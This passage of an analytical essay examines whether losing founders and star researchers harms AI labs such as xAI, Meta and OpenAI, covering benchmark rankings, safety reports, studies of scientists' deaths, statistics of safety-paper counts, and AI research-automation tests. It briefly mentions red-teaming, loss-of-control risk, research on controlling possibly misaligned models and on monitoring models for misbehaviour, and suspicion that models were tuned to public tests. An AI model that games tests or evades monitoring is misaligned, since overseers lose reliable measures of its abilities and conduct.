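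Few of the founders criticised the company when they left. Babuschkin said he wanted to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research. Yang had Lyme disease, and said he had not noticed the symptoms until he pushed himself hard "building xAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026). Wu and Ba spoke warmly of their time there.

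Musk's account was less flattering to the original team. He presented the February exits as part of a reorganisation to improve "speed of execution", according to eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports that he wrote in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He may have pushed some of the founders out, though neither he nor they have said so plainly.

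Money is another possible reason for the departures. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion, and seven of the 11 left within about two months. eWeek expected the merger to prompt more founders to cash in their shares. People who leave because they have become rich might have gone however well the company was doing, unlike people who leave because the research is failing.

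### Grok's decline and recovery

In July 2025, while ten founders were still at xAI, its Grok 4 model briefly ranked first on Artificial Analysis' index. By November, when nine founders remained, Google had overtaken it. In April 2026, Grok 4.20 ranked below Muse Spark. xAI's decline in the rankings began before most of the founders left, so their exits can't explain all of it. The decline may also have contributed to Musk's dissatisfaction with them.

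xAI recovered quickly. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, just over three months after the last founder left. It ranked fourth and scored 16 points more than Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed in August and matched OpenAI's best model.

A new team probably could not have built Grok 4.5 alone in three months. Wang says training a leading model takes many months. Kroiss and other founders may well have worked on the early stages of Grok 4.5, as Google's departed leaders did on Gemini 4.

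xAI also had help from Cursor, a company that makes a popular AI coding tool. Musk agreed to buy it for $60 billion, and the two companies introduced Grok 4.5 together, as Peers, in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, reports. Buying a whole company brings in people who already know how to work together, which is what the inventors in Jaravel and colleagues' study could not quickly replace after a partner died.

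But Grok 4.5 was also three times the size of its predecessor, and the change in its answers suggests that size made a difference. On a test of factual knowledge, its accuracy rose from 35% to 52%, while the rate at which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know rose from 25% to 54%. Artificial Analysis says this is common in larger models, which know more but are also more confident. A better team working at the old size would not necessarily have produced the same pattern.

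xAI had invested heavily in chips long before the merger. Its Colossus data centre in Memphis opened in 2024 with about 100,000 Nvidia chips and soon doubled in size. Musk says he merged xAI with SpaceX to build data centres in orbit, according to Fortune (2026), but those could not have contributed to models released that summer.

### Scores on the old and new indexes

By late summer, both companies seemed to have caught up. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Grok 4.6 behind only Anthropic's models, and Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) did the same for Meta's new model a few weeks later. In October, the index moved to a new version, in which most of the tests use private data. Artificial Analysis' *Meta* and Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI:モデルの知能、性能、料金* give the two companies' scores on it:

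| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Anthropic's best model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Grok 4.5 | 54 | 60 |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 60 |
| August | Grok 4.6 | 61 | 63 |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 66 |
| November, new index | Muse Wonder | 44 | 65 |
| November, new index | Grok 4.7 | 35 | 65 |

Each score can be compared only with the one beside it, because Artificial Analysis also adjusted the older index from time to time. By July, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) listed the original Muse Spark at 43 points instead of 52.

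Anthropic's score of 65 is for Claude Fable 5.2. Meta's 44 is for the ordinary version of Muse Wonder, so the stronger Full version might narrow the gap. Still, Muse Spark 1.3 fell from 62 on the old index to 37 on the new one, and Grok 4.6 fell from 61 to 31, the same score as Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines, a far smaller company. Musk had predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", but it fell far short.

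Labs can't easily prepare for private tests, so Meta and xAI may have been better at the old tests than at the abilities those tests were meant to measure. Llama 4's history makes this suspicion reasonable about Meta. But the new index also covers different tasks, and models that are equally good overall can differ a lot on particular tasks.

### Safety work at the two labs

Neither the Llama authors nor LeCun worked mainly on alignment, so their exits probably cost Meta little alignment research. The rebuild may have added some. Summer Yue, who had led safety research at Scale AI, is the contact for Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). Meta's preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team wrote the report with the company's security team. Meta also tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, a set of simulated high-stakes situations that researchers at Scale AI and the University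 of Maryland developed, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*.

Meta also replaced its safety framework, which had covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control, the risk most closely related to alignment. In a safety report dated 28 April, 20 days after Muse Spark's release, Meta concluded that its safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks enough to release Muse Spark in its own assistant. Meta published another evaluation with Muse Spark 1.1 in July.

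These documents show that Meta tests its models for dangerous behaviour, but they contain little about how much alignment research it does. There seems to be no public count of its safety staff or alignment papers before and after the rebuild. The longer reports don't show that research grew, because regulators and the public also expected more from companies by 2026.

Even less is known about xAI. Ba directed both research and safety, according to Vucense, and it is unclear who took over safety. In February 2026, Musk reorganised the company into four areas: the Grok chatbot, coding, the Imagine video product and Macrohard, a project to run a software company with AI agents. None of these is a safety team, though safety staff could work within them. xAI published a risk management framework in August 2025, but it has released so little research that a before-and-after count of alignment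 papers would be almost meaningless.

The most specific evidence about xAI's safety work comes from a lawsuit. Devin Kim, an engineer who left in September 2025, claims that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns. He says he warned that Grok might encourage discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026). These are one side's allegations, and the companies had not commented when he filed the suit in June 2026. If they are true, the problem existed when nine of the 12 founders were still there, so their later exits did not cause it.

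### Whether money can replace a team

Meta took nine months to produce a competitive model and 14 to rank second only to Anthropic on the old index. xAI took about three and a half and four and a half months to reach the equivalent points, counting from the last founder's exit. Meta's figures are the better guide because it rebuilt most of its technology from scratch, while xAI's new models probably included much of its founders' work. Even Meta's figures slightly understate the recovery time, since the first Llama authors had left two years before the rebuild began.

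Chips and money alone were not enough. Meta was far richer than OpenAI or Anthropic when it released Llama 4, and xAI had one of the world's largest data centres when Grok fell behind. Both companies seem to have needed people who knew how to use those resources well, though at Meta they did not have to be the people who had built the original models.

It is much harder to say how much of the recovery the recruits caused. Both companies added people and computing power at the same time, and having one helps a company get the other, because researchers want chips and investors will pay for more chips if they trust the researchers. A Meta insider who spoke to Big Technology credited Zuckerberg with getting the company both. Muse Spark's efficiency is the best evidence that the recruits contributed, while the best evidence for the role of computing power is the size of Muse Wonder and Grok 4.5.

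Other labs also improved quickly without replacing their teams. Two labs had a model scoring above 50 on the index in early June 2026, and six did by mid-July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). One of the six was Moonshot AI, a Chinese company with far less money, whose Kimi K3 scored higher than Meta's and xAI's models. So Meta might have recovered somewhat even with the old Llama team.

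Even before the new index appeared, some people doubted that the recovery was complete. A Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind the leading labs (*Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026). Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) describes early research problems and difficult internal politics during Wang's first year.

A very rich company can probably return to near the front within a year or so of losing the people who built its models, provided it can hire others who have done similar work elsewhere. This helps the company more than the field when the recruits come from rivals, as many of Meta's did from labs such as DeepMind. A company might not be able to rebuild an alignment team as quickly. Far fewer people have the relevant experience, and no lab seems to have spent nearly as much money trying.

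## How far the studies apply to AI labs

The strongest evidence on losing a researcher comes from cases where researchers died or were dismissed by a government. Researchers who leave AI labs mostly resign, and most of them soon work for someone else. A percentage measured at medical schools could therefore be too high or too low for an AI lab, depending on how the researcher left and where they went.

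### Deaths and departures compared

Some stars resign when their research is already in decline. If a lab has cut a programme's computing time before its leader leaves, colleagues lose less from the departure, so the death studies overstate the loss. They may also overstate it when people expect the departure, since expected deaths seemed to do less harm than sudden ones.

The studies' estimates could also be too low for AI labs, for two reasons. Rivals choose whom to recruit and pay most for the people they value most, whereas heart attacks strike stars regardless of how useful they are to colleagues. A dispute can also frighten the remaining staff, as the dismissals at OpenAI may have done. The estimates are probably too high for a leader who drifts away from a fading project and too low for one whom a competitor has singled out. Telling these cases apart requires knowing when the decline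 began, which was hard to establish at Google.

When a star joins a rival, the old lab loses about as much output as if the star had died, but it falls further behind the rival. In the earlier example, lab A's output fell by 16 papers a year and lab B's rose by 15, so the gap between them shifted by 31 papers, compared with 16 if the star had died. The death studies therefore understate the damage to a company's lead by nearly half. They greatly overstate the loss to the field, because the two labs' combined output fell by only one paper a year.

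This applies mainly to capabilities research, since the old lab can use any alignment methods that the researcher publishes at the new one.

The death studies also mostly measure the loss of one person at a time, with the remaining colleagues still able to work together. People often leave AI labs in groups. Of the four who ran the pre-training experiments for GPT-3, three left OpenAI within a few months. Adding up the effects of three separate deaths would probably understate the lab's loss, because the people most likely to take over the work leave too. Among the medical-school coauthors, those with no other elite collaborator lost about 15% of their output, nearly twice the average. A group exit puts more of the remaining staff in that position. The field loses less than three deaths would suggest, because the people who left can still work together.

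Secrecy can make a lab's loss smaller or larger than the studies suggest. Much of what a lab's researchers know is in code, training records and internal documents, which the company keeps when they leave. To that extent, the studies overstate the lab's loss. But the German professors who kept their posts could still write to specialists in other cities, whereas an engineer at OpenAI can't ask a former colleague at Anthropic about an unpublished training method. A lab's remaining researchers may therefore be worse off after a departure, even though Waldinger found that the remaining professors lost nothing. Secrecy also makes the loss harder to see, because labs rarely publish papers about failed training runs.

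### Who takes over when the equipment is shared

The outsiders who entered medical subfields had their own laboratories and could apply for grants. But a researcher can join a company's alignment programme only if a manager hires them and gives them chips. If managers leave the post empty or give the chips to another team, no newcomers will offset the loss, and the studies will understate the lasting damage.

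Managers can also respond to a departure much faster than a scientific field can. OpenAI named a new chief scientist as soon as Sutskever resigned, while outsiders in medicine took about five years to offset the drop in the collaborators' publications. If a company wants the work to continue and has a successor ready, the studies probably overstate the loss.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending their 2019 results to "big science". Their example is high-energy particle physics, where equipment is so expensive and specialised that one or a few very large teams do most of the research. They write that what follows a star's death in such fields depends on who controls access to the equipment, and that the rules "are likely to favor succession by insiders". They also call it an open question whether their findings hold in industrial research, where market signals help determine which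 approaches people try.

Both warnings apply to a leading AI lab, though chips are easier to share than a particle accelerator. A data centre can run one enormous training job or hundreds of small experiments, so the warning about equipment is most relevant to pre-training large models. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* suggests that universities may be well suited to interpretability, because improving its methods does not require the largest models. Outsiders could take up a departed researcher's interpretability questions, even if they can't test the answers on a lab's best model.

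Azoulay and colleagues tried to check whether equipment mattered by looking at subfields that relied heavily on large clinical trials, the closest thing in medicine to big science. Such trials need a permanent organisation to recruit patients, collect data and monitor results. The estimated effects of a star's death were about the same size in these subfields as elsewhere, but only about 10% of subfields were in this group, too few for a statistically reliable answer.

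This is only mildly reassuring. With so few subfields, newcomers could have been much rarer in trial-heavy ones without the check detecting it. Trial networks also usually involve many hospitals, whereas one company controls a lab's chips. The check does not cover cases where the same person decides who gets the equipment and whether the research should continue.

### Long-standing teams when a field changes direction

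Inventors who lost a partner could not quickly replace one, which suggests that keeping a team together is an advantage. A study of an earlier upheaval in AI gives some reason to doubt this. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet recognised images far better than earlier systems. Deep learning then displaced many of the statistical methods these researchers had built their careers on.

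Bao and colleagues measured persistence by how closely a researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. They used a language model trained on scientific papers to compare titles and abstracts. After 2012, researchers who scored 10 points higher published about 0.28 more papers a year. But their citation rank, relative to researchers who scored 10 points lower, was about 1.8 percentile points worse than it had been before. This penalty was close to zero until 2015 and then grew to about 2.8 points by 2022.

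Researchers tended to stick to their old work if they had recently published a lot, worked in larger teams, or worked in teams whose members had often written together before. Teams with a long shared history also tended to earn fewer citations. After 2013, the teams that kept getting papers into these conferences brought in more new collaborators.

If the same is true of AI labs, a company that loses a long-standing team during a change of direction may lose less than would be expected from the team's record. A rival that hires the whole team may get people who work together smoothly on methods that are becoming less useful. But an experienced team is still the safer choice for a training run that has to work next month.

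When newcomers succeed after a star leaves, the cause may be a new technology rather than the departure. Bao and colleagues contrast their results with the 2019 study of deaths and argue that a new technology can create openings while established stars are still there, by making the stars' expertise less valuable. Reasoning models could therefore have given OpenAI's new lead authors their chance in 2025 even if their senior colleagues had stayed.

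These results are associations, and the evidence is weaker for citations than for output. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 persistent researchers with similar ones who had changed more, the persistent group published 0.84 more papers a year and ranked about one percentile point lower in citations, a difference that could be due to chance. The falling popularity of older topics explained about a fifth of the penalty in the main analysis. Researchers who moved furthest may also have had skills that transferred unusually well to deep learning, so others might not have benefited from making the same move.

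### Counts of labs' safety papers

Counting papers would have made the researchers who stuck to their old methods look like the successful ones. Counting AI labs' safety research has the same weakness, and it is also hard to decide what to include.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, covers January 2022 to July 2024. It includes papers that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind published on their websites, and papers whose first author listed one of those companies as an employer. Delaney, Guest and Williams searched the websites by hand and used software to search a preprint server for titles containing safety-related terms. They then read the titles and abstracts and sorted the 80 papers they kept by topic. Of these, 31 were about human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, and none were about controlling models that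 might be misaligned.

Small mistakes can change the total. An error in the code left some relevant papers out of the first version. The corrected version counts 19 interpretability papers but still credits Anthropic with 12 "out of the 17", where the 17 is presumably left over from the earlier count.

The paper does not break the total down by month or year. The period it covers also ends two months after Leike left OpenAI, when the Superalignment team's last papers were still coming out, so the total would barely reflect the loss of the team.

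*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* covers more papers over a longer period. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. They selected likely safety papers by keyword and had a language model check and sort them. This gave 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from companies. Dividing credit for joint papers among the institutions involved reduced the companies' total to 255, about one in six of their papers.

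Even this larger collection seems to omit the main InstructGPT paper, probably the best-known alignment paper OpenAI published in those years, although it includes an earlier announcement of the same work. Public research output fell between 2023 and 2024 at Google DeepMind, but it also fell at Microsoft and at three of the universities, and departures from AI labs can't easily explain a fall at Carnegie Mellon. The authors suggest that DeepMind was holding papers back for competitive reasons, and incomplete data could account for some of the remaining decline.

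A third count measures safety research as a share of each lab's published research, which avoids some problems with comparing large and small labs. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, up to the end of 2025. A language model classified each item as safety research or not from its title. The safety share had been rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic.

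This more likely reflects a change in what the companies put on their blogs than a change in how well they did at safety. Otherwise, OpenAI would have improved over a period in which it lost most of its best-known alignment researchers, and Anthropic would have got worse as it hired several of them. Anthropic's share would fall if it wrote more about products and coding, even if it did the same amount of safety research. It also publishes much of its alignment work on a separate blog that the count apparently left out. The missing work includes *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, which Schulman coauthored. The count also treats every post as equal, which its author acknowledges is its biggest fault.

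None of the three counts covers the departures of 2026, and the field has changed since they were made. For example, OpenAI's 2025 research on monitoring models for misbehaviour would fit well into the category that was empty in July 2024.

### How many years a count would need

Even with better data, it would be hard to tell whether a departure changed a lab's output, because a single lab publishes too few papers. Suppose a lab averages 20 safety papers a year and the number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that occur at a steady rate. The standard deviation is then the square root of 20, or about 4.5 papers, so a year with 16 papers would be unremarkable even if nobody had left.

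A common standard in statistics is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that the test would detect a real change four times out of five, and would raise a false alarm one time in twenty if nothing had changed. If a is the yearly average before the departure and b the average afterwards, the number of years of data needed on each side is roughly:

7.85 × (a + b) ÷ (a − b)²

For an 8% fall, a is 20 and b is 18.4. The formula gives 7.85 × 38.4 ÷ 2.56, or about 118 years before the departure and 118 after. The table shows the result for falls of different sizes. The last column is for a lab that publishes 10 papers a year, close to the average per company in the 2022–2024 count.

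| True fall in output | Years on each side, at 20 papers a year | Years on each side, at 10 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | About 120 | About 240 |
| 21% | About 16 | About 32 |
| 50% | Between 2 and 3 | Almost 5 |

The first two falls are about as large as those among medical-school coauthors and among collaborators in the stars' subfields. OpenAI's blog goes back only to 2016, so no lab has nearly enough history for anyone to detect an 8% fall.

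The number of years needed is probably higher. Labs often release several papers together, so yearly totals vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution. Researchers would also need a comparison lab to rule out industry-wide changes as the cause. If that lab published 20 papers a year, its random variation would at least double the number of years needed.

Counting a lab's papers could reveal a halving of output within a few years, but not whether the departure or a stricter publication policy caused it. The medical studies avoided small samples by pooling data on thousands of coauthors and the deaths of more than a hundred star scientists. A similar study of AI researchers might be possible with dozens of departures, but the staff of one lab would still count as little more than one observation.

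### AI systems that do research

The studies of deaths cover a period when only other people could take over a lost researcher's work. By September 2026, OpenAI had what it called an automated research intern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to this acceleration of the company's work by calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

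Losing an immunologist who gave suggestions and criticism had a clear effect on coauthors, while losing one who gave technical help did not. Writing code and running experiments were never a star's main contributions, so whether AI systems can do those tasks matters less than whether they can decide which experiments are worth running.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight research problems, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The researchers recruited 24 experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts tried each problem with the same coding agent and limits, and their best attempt became the standard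 for judging the model.

The score compares the chip time a model and an expert need to reach the same result. If the expert takes 20 hours and the model takes 10, the model scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results was doubling about every 15 months.

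These results support the view that star researchers will matter less. A lab that loses someone who is good at designing experiments can give some of that work to many copies of a model the same day, and competitors can't hire the model away. Rivals can often use the same or similar models, so hiring a particular expert should also give them less of an advantage.

The argument that stars will matter more depends on people still choosing which problems to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn gave every participant a problem to solve, so they did not measure the ability to choose a good one. Suppose a star's choice of problems makes each project 10% more valuable. For a team that finishes five projects a year, the gain is worth half a project. If AI enables the team to finish 50, the gain is worth five projects, and the team would lose that much each year if the star left.

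TasteVal also made progress unusually easy to measure. In real research, the scoring method is often hidden. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it on four of the problems, the score of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The fall could be due to chance, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the human experts had been able to see their scores. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, whereas Fable 5.1, a leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check.

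None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn had classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Most people and many of the better models combined published methods in new ways. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to produce results, so the test does not show whether people are better at inventing things.

The balance may differ between capabilities and alignment. A test score shows quickly whether a training method works, and AI systems do best with that kind of feedback. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, points out that automating safety research requires models to do well at tasks whose results are hard to verify. The researchers asked models which of two proposed safety projects experienced researchers would prefer. They reported in August that Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with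 50% for guessing, and estimated that experienced researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time.

The gap is uncertain because it is based on only 92 pairs of proposals, and newer models may already have narrowed it. For now, it suggests that an alignment team would find it harder than a capabilities team to replace a leader's judgement with AI. The test measures agreement with experienced researchers, so if they have all overlooked a promising approach, a model with a perfect score would overlook it too.
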